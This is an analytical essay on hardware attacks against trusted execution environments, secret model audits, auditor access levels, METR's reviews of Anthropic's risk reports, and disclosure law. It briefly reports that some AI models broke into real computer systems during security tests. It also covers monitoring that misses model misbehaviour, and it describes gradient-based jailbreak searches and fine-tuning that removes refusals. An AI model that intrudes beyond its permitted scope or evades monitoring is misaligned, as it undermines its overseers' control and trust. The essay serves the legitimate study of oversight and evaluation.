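| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | under $1,000 |

WireTap took less than 45 minutes to extract a key that Intel's system uses to sign attestations. With this key, the researchers could sign false reports that passed Intel's standard checks. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, extracted sensitive data from protected memory. Both attacks applied to older servers.

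*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes extracting an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, which extends the threat to current hardware. The researchers also ran a language model application without protection and passed Nvidia's attestation by presenting a report from a GPU in a different computer. They did not need to break the GPU because Nvidia's system relies on the processor's attestation, which they could now forge. Most of their other targets were blockchain services, but a key-release service that accepted the same forged evidence would expose a model's weights.

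WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. The same data at the same address is encrypted the same way each time, so an observer can recognise repeated values without decrypting them, as with an unsalted hash. Chuang and colleagues explain that Intel had used stronger encryption in earlier consumer chips, but dropped it in order to protect as much as a terabyte of memory instead of 512 megabytes. Intel told them that a software update could not fix this in existing processors.

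Intel and AMD do not consider these physical attacks their responsibility and leave physical security to whoever runs the data centre. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that such attacks are outside the threats its products are meant to resist. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the same of SEV-SNP and adds that AMD plans no mitigations.

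This division of labour is reasonable if the model runs in a guarded data centre whose operator the lender trusts, but much less reassuring if the lender wants to protect the model from the operator.

### What has changed since

An attestation shows what kind of chip signed it, but not who has the machine. The Ritual review points out that Google publishes the firmware for its confidential servers, so someone could run it in a basement and produce an Intel attestation that looks like one from Google's data centres. Several blockchain networks therefore no longer accept a machine based on its attestation alone, and also require the operator or the individual processor to be on an approved list.

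Intel has proposed Platform Ownership Endorsement, in which a data centre operator signs a statement that it controls a particular machine. This would make attestations more trustworthy but also reveal who hosts the model. When the review appeared, the tools for it were not yet available, and AMD had announced nothing similar.

Physical attacks on servers with DDR5 memory have become cheaper. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses $159 worth of parts to make a server keep old data where it should have stored new data. The processor can decrypt the old data normally but cannot detect that it is out of date. On Intel TDX, the researchers made a virtual machine under their control produce a valid attestation for different, trusted software. A key-release service relies on such an attestation to decide whether to release a key. The attack also affects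 AMD SEV-SNP.

DDRop requires one short visit to install the device. After that, the attacker works entirely through software. De Meulemeester and colleagues list data centre employees, tampering during delivery and government orders as possible ways to get access.

Some newer attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) describes how someone who controls a server's software can read and change memory protected by AMD SEV-SNP, or forge attestations. *SKYFALL* describes another software attack that extracts data from SEV-SNP machines. Chip makers can often fix such flaws with updates, unlike the weakness in memory encryption. The lender must then make sure its list of approved versions excludes the vulnerable ones.

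A customer can verify a genuine attestation from a legitimate server and still send data to a malicious one. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden tested seven ways of tying an attestation to an encrypted internet connection, and none prevented this attack, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). The flaw affected products including Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages privately.

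Intel announced in October 2026 that it would drop SGX after its next generation of server processors and concentrate on TDX (Tom's Hardware, *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*). Physical attacks will remain a threat, since TEE.fail and DDRop both work against TDX.

### Timing and memory access on GPUs

Encryption also leaves the pattern of a computation partly visible. Gu and colleagues intercepted the traffic between an H100 and its host computer and found that Nvidia encrypts the contents of commands but leaves most of the accompanying information readable, such as markers showing where commands begin and end in a queue. The machine's owner can use this information to follow when the software issues commands. One kind of memory transfer also took noticeably longer at 4,096 bytes than at 256 or fewer, so its duration could reveal its size.

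Gu and colleagues also scanned the GPU's control registers, small storage locations that hold its settings and status. Confidential mode hid nearly all of them, but 1,042 still returned values. Nvidia does not document what most of these registers mean, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether they reveal anything important. The researchers reported their findings to Nvidia and recommended encrypting the accompanying information and making the transfer times less informative.

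Running a model across several GPUs creates more traffic to observe. *NVBleed* (2025) describes using timing and activity counters on Nvidia's link between GPUs to identify which of 18 applications was running. Some of the leakage was visible from other customers' virtual machines on Google Cloud. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the H100 does not encrypt this link or the GPU's own memory, and that the newer Blackwell generation encrypts both. Encrypting the link hides the data it carries, but an observer may still be able to tell how busy the link is.

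Nvidia's confidential mode turns off precise timers and profiling tools to reduce leaks. This limits what other software on the GPU can measure, but the machine's owner can still time traffic to and from the GPU with a separate clock.

It is unclear how much an attacker could learn about a language model from its memory accesses, which follow a regular pattern because the model produces tokens one at a time. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of confidential computing, found no systematic study of what such patterns reveal in trusted execution environments. The risk is worth testing because HyperTheft, a 2024 attack, extracted weights by observing how encrypted memory changed.

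### A secret benchmark on a secret model

*Attestable Audits* uses trusted hardware to keep the benchmark questions secret from the developer and the model secret from the auditor. A zero-knowledge proof of a benchmark score doesn't hide the questions from the developer, who has to run the model on them to produce the proof.

The environment starts from public software, generates a key pair and attests to both. The developer and the auditor each check this attestation before uploading the encrypted model, test code and questions. The environment runs the test, publishes a single overall result in a public log with hashes of the model and the test, and then shuts down.

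A customer can later connect to another protected environment that runs the model. This environment loads the weights only if their hash matches the one in the log, and sends an attestation with each reply. The customer can therefore check that the audited model produced the reply, and show a harmful one to a regulator as evidence.

The researchers tested the design on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves with Llama 3.1 8B, an open model they compressed to 4 bits per weight. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering general knowledge, summarising and toxic replies.

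| Set-up | Tokens per second | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Accuracy on general knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected, on processors | 1.84 | $5.80 | 51.4% |
| Unprotected, on the same number of processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 | 52.6% |
| Unprotected, on a GPU, uncompressed | 202 | $0.12 | 58.9% |

By the prices in the paper's table, the protected version cost nearly 50 times as much as the GPU. Protection roughly doubled the cost because the researchers had to rent a larger machine, and most of the rest of the gap came from using CPUs instead of a GPU. The paper gives the overhead as 21.7 times, but this matches the price of the CPUs without protection. The researchers expect protected GPUs to bring the overhead down to as little as five times.

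If the hardware works, the developer learns the score and the hash of the test, while the auditor learns the score and the hash of the model. However, the auditor's code could hide pieces of the weights in the last digits of the score. The developer can't read this code because it is encrypted, whereas a ZkAudit developer can read an audit function before running it. The sandbox that runs the code stops it from interfering with the audit but does not check what the result means. The developer could ask for the score to be rounded to a whole percentage, or ask someone both sides trust to inspect the code.

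A dishonest developer could also use repeated audits to discover the questions. It could train the model to answer badly whenever it sees a particular question, then look for a drop in the score.

The protocol does not stop customers from copying the model through its answers. It also relies on Amazon, which makes the Nitro system and runs the servers. According to the Ritual review, Nitro lacks the memory encryption of Intel's and AMD's products and offers no protection against an Amazon employee with physical access.

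Using several kinds of hardware makes a forged result less likely but a leak more likely. Suppose each of three systems independently has a 5% chance of failing completely. A verifier who requires all three to agree would accept a forged result only if all three failed, a chance of about 1 in 8,000. But each system holds a copy of the secrets, so the chance that at least one leaks them is about 14%.

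### The Weight Custody Manifest

Some customers want to run a closed model on their own servers, for example to keep their data inside the country. The developer then has to protect its weights from the customer who owns the machines. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, released an open standard for this called the Weight Custody Manifest.

The manifest is a signed file that identifies the weights and lists the software and hardware allowed to use them. A key-release service checks each server's attestation against this list and sends the key only if everything matches. The server must renew its permission at regular intervals. If permission lapses, the server should stop using the model and erase the key.

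The public demonstration tests the rules for releasing a key, but not the hardware protection. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the demonstration runs in one ordinary Python program, with invented attestations and a placeholder instead of a real key. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE, who wrote the Agentic AI Foundation article, tried it with one approved measurement and one unapproved measurement, and the program released the placeholder only for the approved one. The standard's 91 public tests also passed, but they skip the cryptographic check of the GPU.

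OPAQUE says it separately ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on AMD and Intel servers in Microsoft's and Google's clouds. That is better evidence that the standard works with real chips, but it isn't evidence that the chips can resist an attack.

The standard is mainly meant for customers who run the model in their own buildings, which gives them the physical access that TEE.fail and DDRop require. As Pogorelec notes, a valid signature cannot show whether an attacker has already extracted the signing key. The renewal rule would not help much either, because someone who had obtained the weights could copy them to a machine that does not enforce the rule. The developer could require the servers to stay in an independent data centre, but would then be relying on the data centre's guards as well as on the standard.

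### Trusting chip makers or trusting cryptography

The best argument for hardware is its low cost. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared protected and unprotected runs on the same server. With good settings, protection slowed language models by about 1% to 3%, including one with 229 billion parameters. Training on eight GPUs slowed by 10% to 13%. At a 3% slowdown, a job that normally costs $100 would cost about $103 with protection, while proving it with FlashProve would cost about $7,200 in GPU time.

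Asad and Grunseid work for a company that sells confidential computing, and they did not test whether the protection is secure. They found slowdowns of 30% to 40% with poor settings. Hardware still adds far less overhead than cryptographic proofs at this scale, and it can run a model's usual floating-point version.

The case for cryptography is stronger when the model is small or the developer needs few proofs. If a bank uses a four-variable formula, a proof can take many times more computation than the formula and still be practical. A chatbot provider could prove only the replies that customers challenge. FlashProve has shown that proofs can cover a 400-billion-parameter model. The verifier needs no special chip, and the developer can keep the weights on its own computers.

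Proof systems and hardware attestation also require trust in different people. Outsiders can examine a published proof system and its code, although they may still miss a mistake, as they did with PLONK. Much of Nvidia's security system is closed, so Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct parts of it from patents and experiments. The Ritual review suggests, while calling this speculative, that Intel and AMD probably keep the root keys for their processors and that a government could order them to hand the keys over.

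Whose secrets are at risk depends partly on who hosts the server. If a lender runs an attested audit of its model on its own server, a flaw in the chip's security could let the lender read the auditor's questions or forge the result, but it would not give the auditor the model's weights. If the auditor owns the server, the same flaw could expose the lender's model.

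## How much must outside auditors see, and what do their reports disclose?

Proofs and attested tests can answer questions that are specified exactly in advance, such as whether a lender approves two groups of applicants at similar rates. Many questions about a frontier model are harder to specify. An auditor may want to know whether a model would help someone make a weapon, or whether its developer would notice if it misbehaved. To find out, she has to run a test, study the result and decide what to try next. What she finds depends on how much the developer lets her see. She then has to describe her findings in a report that rivals and attackers can also read.

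### Structured access

In 2022 Toby Shevlane proposed structured access as an alternative to keeping a model private or publishing its weights. The developer keeps the model on its own servers and lets outsiders use it through a controlled interface. The controls should prevent harmful uses and stop users from escaping the restrictions by modifying the model or building a copy. Commercial chatbot services already work roughly like this.

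An interface designed for customers may not suit researchers. In 2023 Ben Bucknall and Robert Trager studied what outside researchers need from frontier models. Some need the probability of each possible token, or the model as it was before safety training. Others need to fine-tune the model, read its activations, or keep using an old version to repeat an experiment. Bucknall and Trager suggested a separate research interface offering approved people such features.

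Developers have reasons to withhold these features from the public. Token probabilities, for example, let Carlini and colleagues recover the last layer of two OpenAI models. A research interface reduces the risk by limiting who can use it, so its safety depends on how carefully someone vets the researchers. If the developer chooses them, it can also exclude its critics.

### What an auditor misses without the weights

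Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that a rigorous audit needs more than black-box access, in which auditors see only a model's inputs and outputs. They wanted auditors to have white-box access to the weights, activations and gradients, and to see the developer's documents, code and internal test results.

White-box access makes it much easier to search for weaknesses. Suppose an auditor is looking for a 20-token request that makes a model break its rules, and the model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. There are about 2 million ways to change one token in the request. With black-box access, she has to guess which changes are worth trying. White-box access lets her compute gradients, which estimate how much each of the 2 million changes would help in a single pass forwards and backwards through the model. She can then test the few hundred most promising. The estimates are rough,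 so she repeats the process after each change.

Fine-tuning access also helps an auditor interpret a refusal. A model that refuses to explain how to grow a dangerous virus may lack the knowledge, or may have learned not to share it. The auditor can often remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model on examples of answering such requests, and then see what it knows. The difference matters because anyone who stole the weights could remove the refusals the same way.

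Some problems are visible only in the developer's records, so an auditor who can only question the models has no way to find them. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. It had found them by searching about 141,000 transcripts. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. The company discovered the omission in August because it was assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious.

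Casper and colleagues make a good case that more access helps, but it is harder to say how much is enough. A white-box search may find no weakness because the search was poor, and researchers still disagree about how to interpret activations. Some audits need very little access. For example, an auditor can measure a gap in approval rates from the model's decisions alone.

### The developers' case

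A developer who gives an auditor a copy of the weights can't be sure of getting it back. In 2024 a report from RAND, a research organisation, listed 38 ways to steal weights. It recommended that developers reduce the number of copies and the number of people with access to them, both of which increase when an auditor receives a copy.

Evaluators attract attackers. METR (2026) describes two attacks it suffered that year. In March, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's public systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by accident. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive in either case, but it considered both near misses. There seems to be no public case of an auditor leaking a frontier model's weights, though very few auditors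 have held them.

American and European law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a developer that shared its training methods carelessly could lose that protection. A non-disclosure agreement solves this legal problem, but an auditor can't forget what she has learned. If she learns that an expensive training method failed at one company, she could reveal this when she audits a competitor, just by asking why it is trying the same method.

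Anthropic explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. It proposes to give evaluators deep access and let them publish evidence and conclusions. This keeps the secrets from the public, but an evaluator could still leak them.

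Casper and colleagues answer the security argument by pointing out that an auditor can use white-box tools without possessing the weights. She could run her gradient search remotely on the developer's servers, or work on the developer's premises, and take away only the results. This makes the weights harder to steal, but it lets the developer see which tests she runs. It also doesn't protect trade secrets that she reads in documents.

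The main levels of access compare as follows. An auditor may have several of them at once.

| Access | What the auditor can test | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | How the released model behaves and what it refuses | Material for copying the model; the auditor's questions |
| Answers with token probabilities | How close the model came to answering differently; what text it has memorised | The last layer's weights; who or what is in the training data |
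| Fine-tuning, or a version without safeguards | What the model could do if someone removed its refusals | Dangerous answers, if someone steals the auditor's login |
| Activations and gradients on the developer's servers | Weaknesses that ordinary questions rarely trigger; signs that the model recognises a test | Parts of the weights; users' prompts, if the auditor studies real conversations |
| A copy of the weights | All of the above, without the developer seeing the tests | The whole model |
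| Documents, logs and staff interviews | How the developer trains and monitors its models; past incidents | Training methods, plans, results from unreleased models, customers' data |

The second row is the biggest risk for a lender with a four-variable formula, because a few exact scores reveal its whole model. A frontier developer may worry as much about the last row, because a competitor with plenty of chips could benefit more from knowing how to train the next model than from a copy of the current one.

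### Secure enclaves and levels of assurance

In 2024 the nonprofit OpenMined tried out an audit in a secure enclave (also called a trusted execution environment) with Anthropic and the British government's AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute. The aim was to run the institute's confidential questions on a company's confidential model and release only results that both sides had agreed to share.

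The pilot used the old public model GPT-2 and public biology questions in place of real secrets. It showed that the procedure could work, but because nothing was secret, the participants had no reason to attack it. The pilot also didn't test whether a company would trust the procedure with a valuable model. The approach also suits a fixed test better than an open-ended investigation. If the score is surprising, the auditor may want to read the model's answers, and the developer would have to agree to release them.

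A reader of an audit report needs to know how much access the auditor had. In January 2026 Miles Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels for this purpose. At the lowest level, auditors spend a limited time on particular systems and take much of the company's information on trust. At the highest, they would check continuously and could detect an important deception even if the company tried to hide it. Brundage and colleagues treat the first level as a baseline and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The two highest levels need methods that do not fully exist yet.

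The levels would make it harder for a company to present a brief test as a thorough audit. But higher levels require more access, so they also expose more secrets to the auditor. An honest company could reasonably object to taking that risk to rule out a deception it doesn't intend, but the public can't tell in advance which companies are honest.

At present, a developer can often decline outside testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to the British institute for testing.

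### What a report can give away

Even if the audit itself leaks nothing, the written report can. The damage depends on the kind of detail it contains.

Details of training methods mainly help competitors. According to METR's description in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic gave METR measurements from two stages of training, the computing power used in each area, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one for an assessment. A competitor who saw how Anthropic divides its computing power could copy the division without paying for the experiments behind it.

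A weakness usually helps attackers only until the developer repairs it. In 2025 a US government testing centre found flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day and could then discuss them publicly. Weaknesses in a model's behaviour often take longer to repair, because the developer may have to retrain the model. A request that gets round one company's safeguards may also work on another company's model, so one developer's repair doesn't always make the request safe to publish.

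An auditor who publishes her test questions can't safely use them again. She can publish a few examples and retire them, but readers then have to trust that the unpublished questions are similar.

Reports on dangerous capabilities can mislead or inform the wrong people even when they contain no instructions. Suppose an auditor reports that a model can guide a novice through every step of making a toxin except purification. Regulators learn that the model is not yet a complete guide, but a would-be poisoner also learns that he needs other help only with purification. Reporting only an overall result is safer, but other experts then find it harder to judge whether the auditor tested the right steps.

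Transcripts can serve as training data for a competitor's model, especially if they include reasoning that the developer hides from customers. Lucas Sato, who answered readers' questions about METR's 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, wrote that METR left some of the longer extracts from the model's reasoning out of the public report, along with details of an "assurance checklist" and some context about an earlier report to OpenAI. He added that the omissions did not affect METR's conclusions. A few extracts would be of little use for such training, unlike a full set of transcripts.

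A redaction can reveal information. The contents page of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) refers to one model only as "Model 2". The label hides the model's name, but competitors can still learn from it that Anthropic has another model important enough to assess.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic's progress

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and included interviews with about fifteen people. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

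METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that most of the assessment team concluded Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. The report also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

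Readers can check part of the argument. METR used a score that combines many benchmarks and found that Anthropic's scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. But Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks give values from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Outsiders can use these published figures to argue that the true number is below two.

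The case for a lasting acceleration depends heavily on models that outsiders cannot test. Mowshowitz argues that results from the released models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that scores from Anthropic's internal models rule this out. METR couldn't fully check those scores. According to Brinsa, it worked from records and interviews and neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Readers therefore have to trust both METR's interpretation and the records Anthropic gave it.

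Readers have even less evidence for judging whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Someone who thinks a chip shortage will soon slow progress can't find out whether METR considered that shortage or, if so, why it was unconvinced.

Competitors can still learn from the published conclusions. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of it. A competitor can infer that giving its researchers better AI tools may be a good investment, though not which tools or methods worked. This makes Anthropic's reason for the redactions plausible, but it doesn't show that every redaction was necessary. A company that wants to protect its lead would also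 give the same reason.

METR did not endorse Anthropic's reasoning. It told readers they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal", and added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

The assessment also exposed a difference between what Anthropic told the public and what it told METR. Brinsa reports that the public version of Anthropic's August risk report described AI as speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just under 2 and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. The public statement was consistent with that number, but most readers would have imagined something well below it.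 METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two" while revealing hardly any more about how Anthropic trains its models.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

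### METR's review of misalignment risks

METR published a smaller review of a different part of the August risk report on 20 October 2026. That part covered the risk that Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers never intended. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

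Anthropic could have blocked or redacted this review but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's checks. Readers still can't see all the evidence, because the review drew on Anthropic's internal version of the risk report, which contains some examples that Anthropic withheld from the public one. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

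Readers can compare the review with the public risk report and judge whether the reasoning holds up. They can also test Anthropic's released models to judge for themselves how capable the models are. But they can't tell how bad the withheld examples are, or whether the monitoring missed one rare kind of misbehaviour or most kinds. Publishing the examples could show people, and possibly future models trained on the text, what the monitoring fails to catch.

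Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal report, so they saw the examples Anthropic had chosen to include and could not search the logs for worse ones. Their review is therefore much weaker evidence about Anthropic's monitoring than a full inspection would be.

An earlier review shows why outside access is useful even when it doesn't change the verdict. When METR (2026) examined Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR agreed that the risk in question was very low, but it considered the report's evidence inadequate and based its agreement on other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

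The February report also shows that a company can withhold evidence without redacting anything. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the report contained no redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on unpublished tests, monitoring and survey results. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave these out. With a redaction, readers can at least see that something is missing. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that METR received both redacted and unredacted drafts in 2025, so it could see exactly what would be withheld from the public.

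### Who should see the evidence?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as they can. Outsiders would still have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they could judge whether it had interpreted the evidence well and notice if a company had chosen a lenient evaluator. Cotra thinks this matters especially now because there is no settled way to measure the risk of losing control of AI, so a verdict depends largely on the evaluator's judgement.

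She also points out that competitors learn about each other's safety work mainly from public documents. A detailed account of how one company monitors its models could help the others monitor theirs better. Publishing in that much detail would also help them copy methods that speed up research, which was Anthropic's objection to publishing the evidence in November. Sharing safety work conflicts less with protecting research methods if evaluators can separate safety methods from methods for building more capable models, but a better training technique may improve both safety and capability.

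Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable and that evaluators have limited time. When METR investigated another incident, it described its methods in an appendix but did not publish its prompts or code.

In November the House of Commons committee responsible for business and science asked Anthropic for the full version of METR's assessment. Pip White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*. She accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

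The trade-secret argument applies less clearly to Byrne's request, because competitors would learn nothing from a confidential copy unless someone leaked it. Anthropic has also already shown the evidence to METR. But a committee may have less experience than METR in protecting technical secrets, and other legislatures could ask for the same access. Anthropic could reduce the risk of a leak by letting a few people read the report on its premises without taking a copy.

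Anthropic now gives six METR staff access similar to that of its own risk assessors. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026) that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. The company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). These terms should make it harder for Anthropic to suppress an unwelcome conclusion, but they don't guarantee that readers will see the evidence for it.

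### What the law lets developers withhold

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part. The law does not require them to hire an outside auditor.

Developers may redact these documents where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. This would let an investigator, but not an ordinary reader, check later whether a redaction was justified.

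This rule covers documents that developers publish to comply with SB 53. METR publishes its own reports, so what it may reveal depends mainly on its agreement with the developer. METR follows its own transparency policy when it explains the redactions in its reviews of Anthropic, and another evaluator could agree to say less.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal model use to California's Office of Emergency Services. These summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, so officials can learn that an unreleased model poses a risk before the public knows the model exists.

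The EU AI Act similarly gives regulators more information than it gives the public. Since 2 August 2025, providers of new general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. Article 78, the confidentiality rule that also protects a lender's documents, applies to this material. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can evaluate a model through an interface or its source code, and can appoint independent experts to do this.

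Providers must publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Commission's template asks them to name large public datasets and list the websites they collected the most content from, generally the top 10% of domains. For licensed and other private data, providers can give a more general description. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

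The summary protects trade secrets by leaving out individual files and the exact mixture of data. The photographer who suspects that a developer used her pictures could find out whether the website that hosted them was among the main sources, but not whether the developer kept her pictures or filtered them out before training. A small website might not appear in the summary, even if the developer had copied every picture on it.

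## How can an audit be designed to certify without disclosing?

Suppose an evaluator has written 1,000 prompts to test whether a chatbot refuses to help with serious crimes. The evaluator keeps the prompts secret so that the developer cannot train the chatbot to refuse exactly those, and the developer keeps the chatbot's weights secret. Both want to publish a result that outsiders can rely on, without revealing the prompts or the weights.

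MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot test of models in which, according to three Google DeepMind researchers, Google could not see the evaluator's prompts. The researchers expect hiding prompts to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by governments.

The evaluator and the developer can design their audit in six steps:

1. State the claim exactly.
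2. List everything each party will see, including timings and failures.
3. Calculate the most that this could reveal.
4. Make the result coarser until that amount is acceptable.
5. Set a limit on repeated audits.
6. Attack the finished artifact before releasing it.

### Stating the claim

An audit can check an exact claim, such as that the model fixed by one cryptographic commitment refused at least 950 of the 1,000 prompts fixed by another, according to a named grading program. "The model refuses dangerous requests" is too vague to check. Both commitments need a secret salt, or outsiders could test guesses about their contents.

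The claim also has to specify how many times the evaluator submits each prompt, because chatbots choose their words partly at random. A model that refuses a prompt 90% of the time will probably pass if the evaluator submits it once. If the evaluator submits it ten times and requires a refusal every time, the chance of passing falls to 35%.

### What each party sees

Outsiders may see only "pass", but the developer may also see when the test starts and stops, how much computing it uses and whether it crashes. If a refusal takes half a second and a full answer takes five seconds, a run with 962 refusals and 38 answers lasts 671 seconds, and each further answer in place of a refusal adds 4.5 seconds. Anyone who can time the run can therefore calculate how many answers the model gave.

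Publishing the result at a time fixed in advance hides from outsiders how long the audit ran. If the developer hosts the computer, the program must also spend the same time on every prompt, for example by padding each refusal to the length of a full answer.

A developer who can stop a test that is going badly can avoid a "fail", and outsiders may guess why no result appeared. The parties could agree to count any run the developer stops as a fail.

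### Counting bits

If an audit has *N* possible results, it can reveal at most log₂ *N* bits. For the refusal test, the options are:

| What the evaluator releases | Possible results | Most it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| All the replies, averaging 500 tokens | Practically unlimited | About 8.5 million bits |
| Refused or answered, for each prompt | 2¹⁰⁰⁰ | 1,000 bits |
| The number refused | 1,001 | About 10 bits |
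| Pass or fail | 2 | 1 bit |

The figure for the replies assumes a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, which gives about 17 bits per token. Full transcripts would also reveal the prompts.

These limits hold even if the evaluator's test program contains hidden code for extracting weights. A program that can output only "pass" or "fail" can leak at most one bit per run, provided nothing escapes through timing or other side channels. This is useful in designs such as *Attestable Audits*, where the developer cannot read the test code.

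An audit with *N* possible results can multiply someone's chance of guessing a secret in one try by at most *N*, so a pass-or-fail audit can at most double it. Doubling the chance of guessing billions of weights makes no practical difference. But if the secret is whether a patient has a disease, and the chance of guessing right was 50%, doubling it gives certainty. The acceptable number of possible results therefore depends on the secret.

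A few bits can also reveal many facts at once. If the evaluator reports that the model refused all 1,000 prompts, everyone learns the result for each one.

Breaking a total down into categories can reveal almost as much as listing the individual results. Suppose the evaluator has prompts on ten topics, in five languages and four styles, with five prompts for each combination. A table with the number of refusals for each of the 200 combinations can reveal up to 517 bits. If the model refuses 96.2% of prompts and its failures are spread at random, about 165 of the combinations will show five refusals out of five, so the table would reveal the exact results for about 825 prompts.

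Reporting whether a total meets a pass mark reveals much less than reporting the total itself, but only if the parties fix the mark in advance. An outsider who could keep choosing new pass marks could find the exact total in ten questions by halving the remaining range each time.

Comparison queries, which report only the difference in how a model treats two people, are another way to make results coarser.

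### Two totals and one prompt

A differencing attack compares two harmless-looking totals to reveal an individual result. If an evaluator reports that the model refused 962 of the 1,000 prompts, and later reports 961 refusals with prompt 417 left out, then the model refused prompt 417. If the second total is still 962, the model answered it. Anyone who knows what prompt 417 asks then learns whether the model helps with it.

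An evaluator can make this mistake when it replaces prompts to keep its test fresh. MLCommons, an industry body, built its AILuminate safety benchmark with reserve prompts so that it can replace the ones in use, according to MINT Research. If an evaluator replaced one prompt at a time and published exact refusal totals for the same model, a rise of one would show that the model answered the old prompt and refused the new one. Replacing 200 prompts together would reveal only the net change.

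Repeated audits can also expose the prompts to the developer, as in *Attestable Audits*. If the developer submits a version of its model that refuses everything except one suspected request, a total of 999 refusals confirms that the request is in the test. Reporting only whether the model reaches a pass mark of 950 defeats this probe, because the model passes either way. But a developer with many attempts could find a version that only just passes, then make it answer the suspected request and see whether it fails the audit.

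### Adding noise

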